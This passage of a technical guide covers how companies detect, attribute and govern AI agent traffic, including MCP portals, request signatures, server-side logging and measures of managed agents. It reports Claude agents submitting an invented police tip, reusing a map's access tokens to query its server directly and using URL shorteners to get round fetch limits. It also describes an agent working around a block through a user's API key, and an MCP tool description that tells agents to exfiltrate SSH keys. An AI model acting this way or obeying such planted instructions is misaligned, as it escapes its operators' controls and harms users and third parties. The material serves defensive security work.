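Old registrations won't disappear quickly either, because clients can still use dynamic registration with servers that don't support the new method. Many common OAuth providers also require an administrator to register each application by hand, and Gerstenhaber and Johnson say that Cloudflare's MCP portals now support manual registration. The provider will presumably record the same client ID for every agent that connects through the portal, so the team would need the portal's log to tell the agents apart.

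### What a receiving server can verify

A company that runs its own API can check the `User-Agent` header, where callers usually identify themselves, but a program can put any name there. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that even an honest agent may have a reason to give a browser's name, since some websites don't display properly otherwise. Lists of IP addresses aren't much better, because an agent's operator often rents machines from a cloud company, and the addresses don't reliably show who is renting them.

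Meunier and Major's draft describes Web Bot Auth, a protocol in which the agent's provider signs each request with a private key. A signed request has three extra headers, shown here with shortened values and added line breaks:

```http
POST /api HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets.example.com
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agents.example.net"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
  created=1796428800;expires=1796432400;
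  keyid="k7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mV3p...:
```

The ticketing system fetches the provider's public keys from a standard location at `agents.example.net` and uses the matching one to check the signature. If the check succeeds, the signer holds the private key for that public key. As Meunier and Major stress, the signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request.

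The minimum signature is especially weak for tool calls because it covers the hostname and the `Signature-Agent` value but not the path or the body. Someone who captured the request above could attach its signature to a different request to `tickets.example.com` until the signature expired. The draft recommends a signature lifetime of no more than 24 hours.

A signer can protect the request body by including a hash of it, called a digest, in the signature. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic is GET requests. MCP tool calls carry their arguments in the body, so server operators who want to detect altered calls should require the digest.

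Web Bot Auth also doesn't identify the employee. The draft leaves delegation out of scope and warns against keys that belong to a particular person, because other sites could use them to track that person. For the assistant on Ana's phone, a signature could identify the AI provider and the OAuth token could identify Ana. The ticketing system would need both the signature and the token to record that the provider's agent acted for her.

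The protocol is at an early stage of standardization. The responsible IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's history page for *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). An explainer on a personal site, *web-bot-auth*, gives 30 April 2026 as the date for sending finished specifications to the group that approves IETF standards, so the work is evidently behind schedule. The explainer also reports that OpenAI already signs requests from its Operator agent, that Google is experimenting with signatures, and that Cloudflare, AWS and Vercel can verify them.

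Most requests have no signature, and the draft states that a missing signature is not evidence either way. Treating every unsigned request as human would miss most agents, while treating them all as suspicious would flag nearly everyone. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a different system that would let websites limit bots without tying a request to a specific sender. It would protect privacy better, but a security team couldn't use it to trace a ticket to an agent.

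### Adding the agent's name at the server

Cloudflare encountered the attribution problem when it wanted its internal agents to do more than read. *WriteGuard*, by Roe-Meschke and Johnson, illustrates the problem with an imagined engineer named Joe, whose account closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon. Joe has several background agents running across three sessions, and finding the faulty one takes half an hour. Repairing the damage is harder because Joe has also been closing tickets by hand, and the system records all the changes under his name.

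Cloudflare's agents use the employee's login, so an agent can't close a ticket that the employee can't close. Separate agent accounts would have distinguished employees from their agents, but Cloudflare decided against them because it would have had to manage another set of permissions and the connection to the responsible employee would have been less clear.

WriteGuard adds the missing information on the server side. The company assigns each tool a risk tier, and WriteGuard uses the tool's settings to decide what to do before the tool runs. Roe-Meschke and Johnson give three examples from GitLab, a service for managing code:

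- When an agent reads a proposed code change, WriteGuard passes the call through unchanged.
- When an agent adds a comment, WriteGuard puts a label in the text to say that an agent session wrote it on behalf of a particular person. It also sends an event to a central log.
- When an agent tries to merge the change, WriteGuard blocks the call and records the attempt, because merging typically starts a deployment.

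The central log includes the server, tool, risk tier, outcome, user, client and duration, but omits values that WriteGuard considers secret. An investigator could search for tickets closed by Joe's agents and exclude those he closed by hand. Because the logging happens on the server, Joe can't avoid it by changing a setting in his agent.

The visible label has to go in a text field. A comment has one, but a status change from "Open" to "Done" may not, so investigators would probably have to rely on the central log for the tickets in the story. The label also depends on what the client reports about itself, unless something else verifies the client's identity.

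WriteGuard protects only the servers that use it. Cloudflare's internal portal connects 27 MCP servers, up from 13 in April, but an agent that calls the ticketing system's ordinary API with Joe's token would bypass them all. WriteGuard is in private beta for customers, and Cloudflare is still working out what guarantees they need about events reaching the log. Roe-Meschke and Johnson don't report how much faster investigations have become, so the only evidence for WriteGuard so far is its sensible design and Cloudflare's decision to use it.

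### Rate and timing

A company without such labels might look for activity that is too fast for a person. A thousand tickets an hour is one every 3.6 seconds, and nobody can read and close tickets that fast all afternoon. An alert set at that rate would have caught Joe's agent well before 4 p.m.

A script that moves old tickets to a new system would set off the same alert, and so would Joe if he closed 500 tickets with one click. An agent that closes one ticket every ten minutes during working hours looks much like a person. An agent that works at 3 a.m. stands out more, but so do backups and scheduled reports that run at that hour.

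Comparing an account with its own history helps somewhat. If `svc-support` has created about 200 tickets every night for a year, another 200 tonight mean little, but 200 at noon are worth checking. A client ID improves the comparison because it lets the team separate Joe's browser from Desk Assistant. Without one, the team can tell that a sudden rise in activity is probably automated, which is often enough reason to stop it, but they still have to find out whether an agent caused it.

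### What each kind of log misses

Some vendors go further and argue that companies should rely on application records instead of monitoring the network. Obsidian Security's *Catch Unsanctioned MCP Servers* (2026) calls the network "the wrong place to look". Obsidian sells a product that collects records from platforms where agents run, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock.

A gateway that decrypts traffic can recognise many MCP calls, although Obsidian argues that they look identical to legitimate API traffic. The MCP version published six days before Obsidian's article also puts the tool's name in a header. Such a gateway monitors calls as they happen, so Obsidian's objection that a static scan can't show which tools a server offers doesn't apply to it. Obsidian also argues that many servers run inside developer tools, which is right for servers that use stdio.

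Obsidian and Cloudflare each describe the part of the problem that their own products handle well. Obsidian acknowledges that its runtime monitoring doesn't cover local and on-device agents. Cloudflare's Gerstenhaber and Johnson write that the network offers the broadest view of remote MCP traffic when it travels over paths the company manages.

| What happens | Gateway with TLS inspection | Device records | Account and application logs |
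|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted assistant opens a ticket with Ana's token | Nothing | Nothing | The consent grant and the new ticket |
| A coding agent on a managed laptop calls an outside MCP server that needs no login | The call, with user and destination | The agent and, with continuous telemetry, the connection | Nothing |
| An agent on that laptop reads a folder through a stdio server | Nothing | The agent and the server | Nothing |
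| A home-made agent on that laptop requests invoices with Ana's token | An ordinary API request | A probable agent | Requests under Ana's name |
| An employee types customer details into a personal agent on a personal laptop | Nothing | Nothing | At most, the employee's earlier visit to the customer's record |

The invoice request takes the most work to trace because each system has only part of the evidence. The billing log might show 400 requests with Ana's token at 10:03, and a device scan at 10:00 might have found a Python program on her laptop with a connection to a model. That program is a likely source, but another script on the laptop could have sent the requests. If the company also keeps continuous telemetry, it can check which process connected to `billing.example.com` at 10:03.

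## Sorting detected flows and deciding what to do with them

Suppose the security team confirms from the process log that a Python program on Ana's laptop sent the 400 invoice requests. The team still has to decide what to do. The program could be useful automation that nobody registered, or it could be copying customer records somewhere they shouldn't be. Analysts will find flows like this in gateway logs, device scans and account records, and two analysts who look at the same flow should reach the same decision.

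### Five questions, in order

The team can ask five questions about each flow:

1. Is the agent managed, with an inventory entry, an owner and the company's controls?
2. Is the destination approved? A destination can be approved, refused or not yet reviewed.
3. Did the call take the approved route? For an MCP server behind a portal, that means the portal. For an ordinary API, it might mean a registered application with its own token.
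4. Does the call read data or change it?
5. How sure is the attribution? The evidence may tie the flow firmly to a person but only loosely to an agent, or the reverse.

A script can answer the first three questions by looking up the agent, the host and the source of the traffic. The fourth usually takes some knowledge of the tool, and the fifth takes an analyst's judgement, so it makes sense to leave them until last. Any answer can be "unknown". If the company exempts a host from decryption, the team may know the destination but nothing about the tool, in which case it shouldn't record the call as a read.

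Read requests are generally safer than write requests when the data is in the company's own systems. The distinction offers much less protection when the server is outside the company, because even a read request can carry data out.

A tool's name is weak evidence of what it does. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed services, describes a server with a tool called `add` that supposedly adds two numbers. The tool's description contains instructions for the agent to read the user's Cursor configuration and private SSH key, which can give access to other machines, and to send both as an extra argument. The server's name includes "Malicious", and Censys takes it for a deliberate demonstration, but an analyst sorting by tool name would still have put `add` with the harmless reads.

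The HTTP method doesn't help assess a call's risk either, since every MCP message from a client is a POST. For approved servers, the company can assess risk once, at approval, by giving each tool a risk tier as Cloudflare does in WriteGuard.

Whether a flow is sanctioned depends partly on what the agent was supposed to be doing, which the five questions don't cover. Network and account logs rarely contain the agent's task. An unexpected change to data is the best available sign that someone should find out what the task was.

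### Six flows put through the questions

| Flow | Managed? | Destination approved? | Approved route? | Reads or changes? | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A registered coding assistant sends source code to a review tool at `tools.example.com`, which a developer found in a public repository | Yes | Not reviewed | None exists | Reads, but source code leaves the company | Strong |
| The same assistant creates tickets at the approved ticketing server's own address | Yes | Yes | No, it skipped the portal | Changes | Strong |
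| A home-made script on Ana's laptop requests 400 invoices with her token | No | Yes | Unclear | Reads | Strong for the laptop and process, weaker for whether a model chose the calls |
| A contractor's personal agent opens a document through the portal | No | Yes | Yes | Reads | Strong for the contractor, weak for the agent |
| The shared account `svc-support` creates 200 tickets at noon | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Changes | Weak |
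| A test agent submits a false tip to a police website | Yes | In effect, yes | Yes | Changes | Strong for its operator, absent for the police |

The call to `tools.example.com` is shadow MCP, and the direct call to the ticketing server is portal bypass. The same registered assistant made both calls, so a team that checked only its agent inventory would find nothing wrong with either.

Ana's script is harder to classify because the company has never decided whether employees may use their own tokens in scripts. Many companies will find the same gap. The billing system accepted her token, but nobody had approved or refused the route. The team should probably settle the rule before treating her script as a violation.

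The contractor's agent is the least urgent of the six because its only problem is that it isn't in the inventory. The noon tickets look worse because something is changing data and nobody knows what, but disabling the `svc-support` account would also stop the nightly import it runs.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The test agent in the last row is a real case. On 18 July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It is one of the cases behind Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026.

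The agent was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. The agent reached a page about a homicide and wrote in the tip form that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named there, though the page contained no description. Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing sample content and not trying to mislead anyone.

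Anthropic ran the agent itself, so it is fair to count it as managed. The task allowed any webpage, so every destination was in effect approved, and the agent used the website's form in the normal way. This flow stands out only on the question about reading and changing. MCP detection would not have helped, because the agent submitted an ordinary web form.

Holding every form submission to an outside site until a person approved it would have stopped the tip, but it would also have delayed many harmless searches. Those delays would seriously hinder an agent that has to perform tasks on arbitrary websites and only slightly affect one that just needs to read pages.

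The agent left the name and contact fields empty, so the police couldn't trace the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

Anthropic was in a much better position to notice, but Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, dates its discovery to 28 September, 72 days after the submission. The police say Anthropic notified them nine days later, on 7 October, while Anthropic's note gives 8 October. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Detection took up most of the delay, so faster reporting alone would have made little difference. A company that records its agents' actions could easily have the same problem if nobody searches the records for unexpected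 changes.

In another case from the report, Claude Mythos 5 used valid access tokens from the configuration of a local government's online property map to query the server behind the map directly. This closely resembles portal bypass, because the map was open to the public but the direct route wasn't. In other cases, Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. A team that labels only the first address in such a request will label the shortening service instead of the page it leads to.

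Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked all the described cases when the company tested it. That is a reasonable first check, but blocking known cases is easier than catching new ones.

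### Labelling destinations

The team needs a list of approved destinations to check traffic against. Cloudflare's tutorial uses the company's own list of portal hostnames. A script compares each host in the gateway's logs with that list and labels matches "portal" with low risk and everything else "shadow" with high risk.

This split gives portal bypass and shadow MCP the same label, though they need different responses. It may also report the portal's own approved calls as shadow MCP. If the portal's calls to outside servers pass through the gateway, the log could list them under the outside server's hostname. Traffic Source, a newer field in Cloudflare's logs, prevents this error by marking calls that come from a portal.

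More dangerously, the tutorial's code checks whether a hostname contains an approved name, so it would label `mcp.yourcompany.com.example.net` as the company's portal. Whoever controls `example.net` can create that hostname. The script should require the whole hostname to match an approved name.

For outside services, a team can buy or subscribe to a catalogue that matches hostnames to products. Microsoft's covers more than 31,000 cloud applications and will presumably recognise most well-known vendors, but it won't list a server that a colleague put online last night. A missing entry is a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence of danger. A match can also be misleading, because the vendor may have added an MCP server at the same hostname since the company approved the service.

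Many small MCP servers have no domain of their own. Padilla notes that developers commonly use shared hosting platforms such as Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces, which give each project a name under a common domain like `vercel.app`. Approving or blocking the whole domain would also approve or block many unrelated projects, so a company has to list each server's full hostname.

IP addresses are a worse basis for labels than hostnames. By late April 2026, Censys had found 12,520 MCP services and could reach 7,697 of them (61.5%) by IP address alone. One address hosted 177 services and another hosted 141. An analyst learns very little from a label on an address shared by so many services, and cloud companies regularly reassign addresses to new customers.

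An approved server can also change while its address stays the same. Censys compared servers by hashing the sorted list of their tool names, and a company could do the same for its approved servers, requesting each server's tool list daily and reviewing the server again if the hash changed. The hash should also include the tools' descriptions and argument schemas. In the WhatsApp demonstration described earlier, the attack was in a description, so a hash of names alone could have missed the switch. A hostile server could still send the checker one list and the agents another, so it would be better to hash the lists that pass through the portal.

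### How quickly public servers come and go

Padilla's scans in July 2026 suggest that a list of public MCP servers can go out of date within days. His scanner collected candidate web addresses from eleven sources, including code repositories, MCP directories and logs of newly issued certificates. It then tried to open an MCP connection to each address and confirmed the servers that completed the opening exchange.

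| Date | Candidates | Confirmed servers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not tracked | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

The four scans confirmed 640 different servers. Of the 464 that responded on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. Padilla attributes this to servers that developers run only briefly, such as previews of unfinished software, automated test runs and programs on laptops that go offline.

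Some of the 193 may still have been there. The scanner timed out each connection after ten seconds, and Padilla doesn't describe a retry. Hosting platforms often put idle programs to sleep, so one that was slow to wake could have failed the check.

If both scans worked equally well, servers dropping out and coming back at random should produce about as many gains as losses. The 24 July scan lost 193 servers and gained 25, so sleeping programs and brief outages would account for at most about 25 of the losses.

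But the two scans may not have worked equally well. Between 18 and 21 July the number of confirmed servers more than tripled while the list of candidates grew by 13%, and it is hard to believe that three times as many servers were really running. The scanner's success evidently varied a lot from run to run. If it simply had a bad day on 24 July, the true number of servers might not have fallen at all. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same formula, with the 271 servers that appeared in both scans, gives

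$$N \approx \frac{464 \times 296}{271} \approx 507$$

A constant population of about 507 servers would produce Padilla's numbers if the scanner reached 92% of them on 21 July and 58% on 24 July. Real churn over the three days could therefore be anything from very little to about 40%. Retrying the 193 missing servers a few hours later, and again the next day, would have mostly settled how much of the churn was real.

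The servers a company's employees use probably change more slowly. Many will belong to established vendors and require a login, and Padilla's method tends to leave out such servers. A company can give each approved destination a review date and avoid deleting an entry after a single failed check. When a server is permanently gone, the company should withdraw its approval promptly, because a stranger may be able to take over the server's old name or address.

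Padilla also tested 414 of the confirmed servers and found that 380 of them (91.8%) didn't use OAuth. Some of those 380 required an API key or a fixed token instead, so not all of them were open to anyone. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of the 464 servers (23%) let callers use their tools without any credential.

The selection of servers also pushes the 91.8% up. A server that required an OAuth login before the opening exchange would have failed the confirmation step, and Padilla says he tested only servers that didn't require authentication, though this is hard to reconcile with the keys and tokens he reports. The figure describes servers that respond without authentication and can't be applied to MCP servers in general.

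Censys counted far more servers than Padilla's 640. It began scanning for MCP on 24 April 2026, had found 12,520 services by 28 April and had more than 21,000 by 6 May. An increase of two-thirds in eight days mainly suggests that its scanner was still finding existing services. Censys scans addresses across the internet, while Padilla started from published lists and search results and took no more than 500 results per query from Censys itself. Both describe their counts as incomplete.

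Neither number is a count of working servers. Censys never called a tool, so it doesn't know which ones work, and it suspects that some of the servers are dummies or traps for attackers. An earlier count by the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers without authorization controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). Most of the difference between 1,000, 21,000 and 640 may come from how each group searched, rather than from a boom followed by a collapse.

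Such lists can help a security team identify a destination that appears in its logs. They can't help much with servers that reject unknown users, which probably include most of the ones employees pay for.

### Why portal bypass needs a control at the server

With shadow MCP, the company has no say over the server, so it has to act on its own side, mainly at the gateway. With portal bypass, it has approved the server and may even run it. Gerstenhaber and Johnson give a single gateway rule that blocks both:

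```text
experimental.is_mcp == true and not traffic.onramp in ("mcp_portal")
Action: Block
```

The first condition selects traffic that the gateway recognises as MCP, and the second excludes calls from the portal. A team should test the rule before relying on it, because as written it could also block an employee's connection to the portal, since that connection is MCP traffic and starts on the employee's laptop. Gerstenhaber and Johnson recommend combining such rules with a condition on the destination, and that condition could exempt the portal's hostname.

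Even a correct rule works only on traffic that the gateway decrypts. Ana can still reach the ticketing server's direct address from her phone, a hosted assistant can reach it from the provider's data centre, and an agent on a company laptop can reach it if the company exempts that host from inspection. The ticketing server receives all of these requests, so it is the only place where the company can refuse them all.

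Gerstenhaber and Johnson list three ways to do this. The company can put an access policy in front of the server, have the server accept requests only from the portal's IP addresses, or use an enterprise login that the server itself enforces. The IP restriction is the simplest, but it works only if the portal has its own addresses, separate from the ones employees' ordinary traffic uses to leave the company.

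An outside vendor's server is harder to restrict because the company depends on the controls the vendor offers. If the vendor lets customers choose which applications can obtain tokens, the company could allow only the portal's client ID. It would also have to turn off personal API keys. Otherwise an employee could give a key to an agent, which could then call the vendor's ordinary API without MCP.

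The portal has to work with the company's approved servers before the company makes it compulsory. When Gerstenhaber and Johnson wrote, Cloudflare's portals couldn't connect to servers on private networks and didn't support some login providers' requirements, such as custom headers or personal access tokens. A company that blocked all direct MCP traffic under those conditions could leave employees with no way to reach servers it had approved.

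### Matching the response to the flow

| What the team found | First response | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow MCP with nothing confidential in the requests | Observe, and ask the employee what the server is for | Approve it and move it behind the portal, or block it |
| Shadow MCP with confidential data, or a server known to be malicious | Block direct connections at once | Find out what left the company and replace any exposed credentials |
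| Portal bypass | Help the employee switch to the portal | Restrict the server to portal traffic and block direct connections |
| An unmanaged script calling an approved API | Contact the owner of the token | Register the script and give it its own token with narrower scopes |
| An unmanaged agent using the portal | Observe | Register it, or limit what such agents can read |
| Unexpected changes under a shared account | Find the program, and pause the account if damage is continuing | Give each program its own credential |
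| A managed agent acting outside its task | Stop the agent and undo the change if possible | Require approval for that kind of change |

The response should be no more drastic than the evidence for the attribution justifies. Blocking one connection is easy to reverse, so a probable match is enough. Suspending Ana's account or reporting her to her manager requires stronger evidence than a Python process that was running at the time of the connection.

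Observing traffic before blocking it takes little effort, because Cloudflare's gateway records the MCP label and source of decrypted requests even without a blocking policy. A team can search two or three weeks of logs using the conditions in its planned rule and see which employees and servers the rule would have blocked. It may find that half the calls the rule would have blocked went to one popular server that nobody had thought to put behind the portal.

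Observation needs an end date, though. An employee who has used an unreviewed server for six months while the security team watched can reasonably assume the company doesn't mind.

### Whether blocking pushes agents out of sight

The usual objection to blocking, which has some merit, is that employees will carry on where the company can't see them. A developer who loses a useful tool server at work can open a personal laptop, paste in the same source code and get the same answer. The code still leaves the company, but the gateway, which used to record the user, the server and perhaps the tool, now records nothing.

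The objection is much weaker when the agent needs something that only the company can provide. If the ticketing server accepts only portal traffic, an employee can't get around the restriction by using a personal laptop. Restricting approved servers is unlikely to hide their use, provided the company has also closed the ordinary API. Blocking outside servers is more likely to hide use, especially if the employee can copy the data by hand.

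Gerstenhaber and Johnson write that an approved path is useful only if it reaches enough of the servers that employees need. Cloudflare has an interest in saying so because it sells portals, but the reasoning holds for any company's approved route. Few people will bother with a second laptop if approval takes an afternoon, but more will if it takes two months.

A block can also send traffic elsewhere without any employee intending it. Fortune reports that most of the behaviours Anthropic disclosed are forms of what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around the restriction instead of stopping. Those cases come from Anthropic's tests and internal work, so they don't show how often an office coding agent would do the same. For example, if the gateway blocked an agent's call to the ticketing server, the agent could find Ana's API key in a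 settings file and send the request to the ordinary API. The MCP logs would show a successful block, but the ticket would still be created. After introducing a rule, the team should search for plain API calls from the same devices in the minutes after each block.

The company should block malicious servers immediately. For servers that are merely unreviewed, it can first open the approved route, then announce a date for the block and tell employees how to request a server that is missing. An explanation on a gateway's block page may never reach the employee, because an MCP client receives it instead of a browser. The company should therefore also send the explanation by email or through a notice on the device.

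The company can then check where people went. Suppose a new rule affects 40 employees. A week later, 25 of them appear in the portal's logs and five have started making direct API calls. The other ten have no visible agent activity. They may have stopped using agents or moved to their own laptops, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

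## Measuring the share of managed agents over time

After a few months of registering agents and blocking servers, a security team will want to know whether more of the company's agents are under management than before. The obvious measure is the observed managed share:

$$S_{\text{obs}} = \frac{M}{M + U}$$

Here $M$ is the number of managed agents and $U$ is the number of unmanaged agents that the team's monitoring has found. A team that has 120 managed agents and has found 40 unmanaged ones would report a managed share of 75%.

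The share of managed agents doesn't seem to have a published standard definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing security guidance that will cover single agents and groups of agents. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, the project has so far produced a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. (The title follows an executive order that told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, has published the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) and a separate workbook that helps teams track their safeguards across agents and MCP components. Tracking safeguards is related to measuring the managed share, but the two quantities are different.

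In the meantime, people write their own definitions. IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices* gives as an example the percentage of active AI use cases with an assigned owner. Prediction Guard's *How to measure AI governance compliance*, a vendor's blog post, divides the number of AI systems with enforced controls by "Total AI systems", which assumes the company already knows the total. Two companies that both report 75% may therefore have measured different things, and comparing them is of little use unless they also publish their definitions.

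### What counts as one agent

Microsoft's own products count agents in several ways. Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type, so an employee who runs Claude Code on two laptops has two agents. Microsoft's Shadow AI page has one entry for each product, such as OpenClaw, and lists the number of devices and users for each. In the registry of Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing a company's agents, a chatbot that someone builds once and shares with 300 colleagues would normally count as one agent.

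Adding counts from the registry and Defender together can badly distort the managed share. Suppose 300 people share one managed chatbot and another 300 each run an unmanaged coding assistant on a laptop. The combined count has one managed agent and 300 unmanaged ones, so the managed share is 0.3%, even though half of these people use a managed agent.

Defender's unit is a reasonable choice for software on laptops, since each installation has its own settings and its user's privileges. For hosted agents, the team could count each combination of user and agent instead. The team also needs a rule for sub-agents, which may exist for only a few seconds. The simplest rule is to count only the agent that started them.

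### What "managed" requires

A managed agent must have an inventory entry, a current owner and working controls, and each requirement lowers the share. Suppose a team has found 200 agents and 150 are in the inventory. If 20 of the 150 list an owner who has left, and another 20 have a current owner but no working controls, the share is 75% by inventory entry alone, 65% with a current owner and 55% with all three.

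In its Agent Map, a visual inventory of agents, Microsoft defines unmanaged agents differently, as those created or managed outside Agent 365, without its risk protection and observability. An agent that a company controls well with another vendor's product would therefore count as unmanaged. Agents inside Agent 365 whose owners have left would still count as managed, though they would appear under a separate heading, "Agents without owners". A team can use Microsoft's figure, but should first subtract these ownerless agents from the managed total.

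The measure also needs a rule for agents awaiting approval, which have a request on file and perhaps an owner. Counting them as managed would let the share rise as the approval queue grew.

### How recently an agent must have been active

An agent counts as active if it has done something within a set period, called the activity window. The choice of window determines whether December's count includes an agent last used in April.

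Most of the activity figures in Microsoft's Agent 365 cover up to 30 days. An agent that prepares one report a quarter will appear in a 30-day window only about a third of the time. If it runs in the first week of each quarter and the team measures in the last week, it will never appear. A window covering the whole quarter suits a quarterly figure better. It also gives hourly device scans more chances to find agents that run intermittently.

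A team that gets its data from a 30-day report can save the report each month and combine the lists from three months. It has to match names across the lists, because adding the three monthly totals would count a user who appears every month three times.

The first figures in a series can also be misleading. Agent 365 counts usage only from when a company activates its licences, so ten days later the "30-day" total of hours worked by agents covers only ten days. The total will keep rising for another 20 days even if daily use stays the same.

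### Counting by agent, by user and by request

The share also depends on whether the team counts agents, the people who use them or the requests they send. Here is a small department on one day:

| Employee | Managed agent | Unmanaged agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Desk Assistant, 50 requests | Home-made script, 1,550 requests |
| Ben | Coding assistant, 200 requests | None |
| Chloe | Coding assistant, 150 requests | None |
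| David | None | Personal agent, 50 requests |

Three of the five agents (60%) are managed. Two of the four people (50%) use only managed agents, and three (75%) use at least one. Managed agents sent 400 of the 2,000 requests (20%).

Registering either Ana's script or David's agent and giving it proper controls would raise the managed share of agents to 80%. The managed share of requests would reach 97.5% with Ana's script but only 22.5% with David's agent.

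The count of agents is a good headline figure because it corresponds to the inventory, and somebody has to resolve each unmanaged agent. The count of users is better for planning whom to contact. The count of requests helps to identify heavy automation such as Ana's script, but it is a poor measure of risk because one of David's 50 requests could contain the entire customer list.

Request counts also vary with the software. Microsoft warns that its count of tool calls can be too high because it includes interactions such as the opening exchange between an agent and a server. Upgraded MCP clients send fewer messages for the same work, sometimes only one where an older client sends four. If managed and unmanaged agents each make 1,000 such calls and only the managed agents upgrade, the managed share of requests drops from 50% to 20% even though the work hasn't changed. Counting only `tools/call`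 requests avoids this distortion.

### When better detection makes the figure fall

The team usually knows about all its managed agents, because they are in the inventory. It knows only the unmanaged agents that its monitoring has found. If the monitoring finds a fraction $c$ of them, the true share is

$$S_{\text{true}} = \frac{M}{M + U/c}$$

Suppose a company improves its monitoring between two quarters:

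| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed agents | 120 | 150 |
| Unmanaged agents found | 40 | 90 |
| Coverage of unmanaged agents | 40% | 90% |
| Unmanaged agents present | 100 | 100 |
| Observed managed share | 75% | 62.5% |
| True managed share | 54.5% | 60% |

The company brought 30 more agents under management, and the number of unmanaged agents stayed at 100. The true share of managed agents rose by more than five points, but the reported share fell by 12.5 points. A manager who sees only the reported figure could easily conclude that the programme is failing and that the new sensor coincided with a surge in shadow AI.

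As long as some unmanaged agents go unnoticed, the observed share of managed agents is too high. A company with no detection would find no unmanaged agents and could report 100%. This makes the observed share a bad basis for a security team's bonus, since a better detector would find more unmanaged agents, which would lower the share and reduce the bonus.

Coverage can change a lot between quarters. Defender's list of recognised agents more than doubled between June and October 2026, so a customer might have seen dozens of newly detected agents that had been on its laptops since spring. Coverage can change even when the team does nothing, because the gateway's header test recognises more clients as they upgrade to the new version of MCP.

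One remedy is to report coverage beside the share, as a range because the company will rarely know it exactly. If coverage was between 30% and 50% in the first quarter, the true share was between 47% and 60%. If coverage was between 80% and 95% in the second, the true share was between 57% and 61%. The true share probably rose, but the company can't be certain because these ranges overlap.

The team could roughly estimate coverage with little effort by installing 20 harmless unapproved agents on ordinary laptops, with different routes to a model and different tool servers, and counting how many the monitoring finds. The estimate will probably be too high, because the team will plant the kinds of agents it already knows about.

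The other remedy is to keep one series from an unchanged set of sensors. In the example, the old sensors would still have found about 40 of the 100 unmanaged agents in the second quarter, so the old series would have risen from 75% to 78.9%. Both figures are much too high, but the series correctly shows an increase. The team can publish the new series alongside the old one and judge the new series' trend from the second quarter onwards.

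To recalculate the old series after adding a sensor, the team has to record which sensors found each agent, and when. It can then leave out agents that only the new sensor found. Likewise, if a catalogue updates itself, as Defender's does, the team could restrict the old series to the agent types that the catalogue recognised in the first quarter. This won't correct for upgraded MCP clients, but it removes the larger jumps.

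Vendors sometimes end a data series by replacing a report. Microsoft's earlier report on Copilot agents let administrators view 7, 30, 90 or 180 days of use. Microsoft (2025), a notice first published in September 2025 and updated in July 2026, announced a replacement that covers at most 30 days. A company that had been tracking the 180-day figure could no longer continue it from the report alone. According to Microsoft, the replacement's data also begins on different dates for different kinds of agent: 19 August 2025 for one kind, and 11 November 2025 for SharePoint agents and custom engine agents. A rise in November 2025 could therefore be due entirely to the report including more kinds of agent.

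### Estimating how many agents nobody found

A company with two separate sources of detections can estimate its coverage from how much the two sources overlap. This method, called capture–recapture, also gave the estimate of about 507 servers from Padilla's two scans. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have used it to estimate the number of faults in a large codebase.

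Suppose that at another company the device scan finds 60 unmanaged agents, the gateway finds 50, and 20 agents are on both lists. The scan found 20 of the gateway's 50, or 40%. If it also finds 40% of all unmanaged agents, its 60 imply a total of 150. Chapman's formula makes a small correction to this reasoning, because the simple version tends to be wrong for small samples:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{61 \times 51}{21} - 1 \approx 147$$

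Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the number of agents on both. The company has seen 90 different agents (60 + 50 − 20), so by this estimate it has missed about 57 and its coverage is about 61%. If it also has 150 managed agents, its observed managed share is 62.5%, but its estimated true share is about 51%.

The estimate has a wide margin of error. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies Chapman's formula to two methods of classifying text and gives the usual formula for the variance:

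$$\text{Var}(\hat{N}) = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)(n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}$$

For the lists of 60 and 50, this gives a standard error of about 19.6 and a 95% interval of roughly 109 to 186 unmanaged agents. The managed share could then be anywhere from 45% to 58%.

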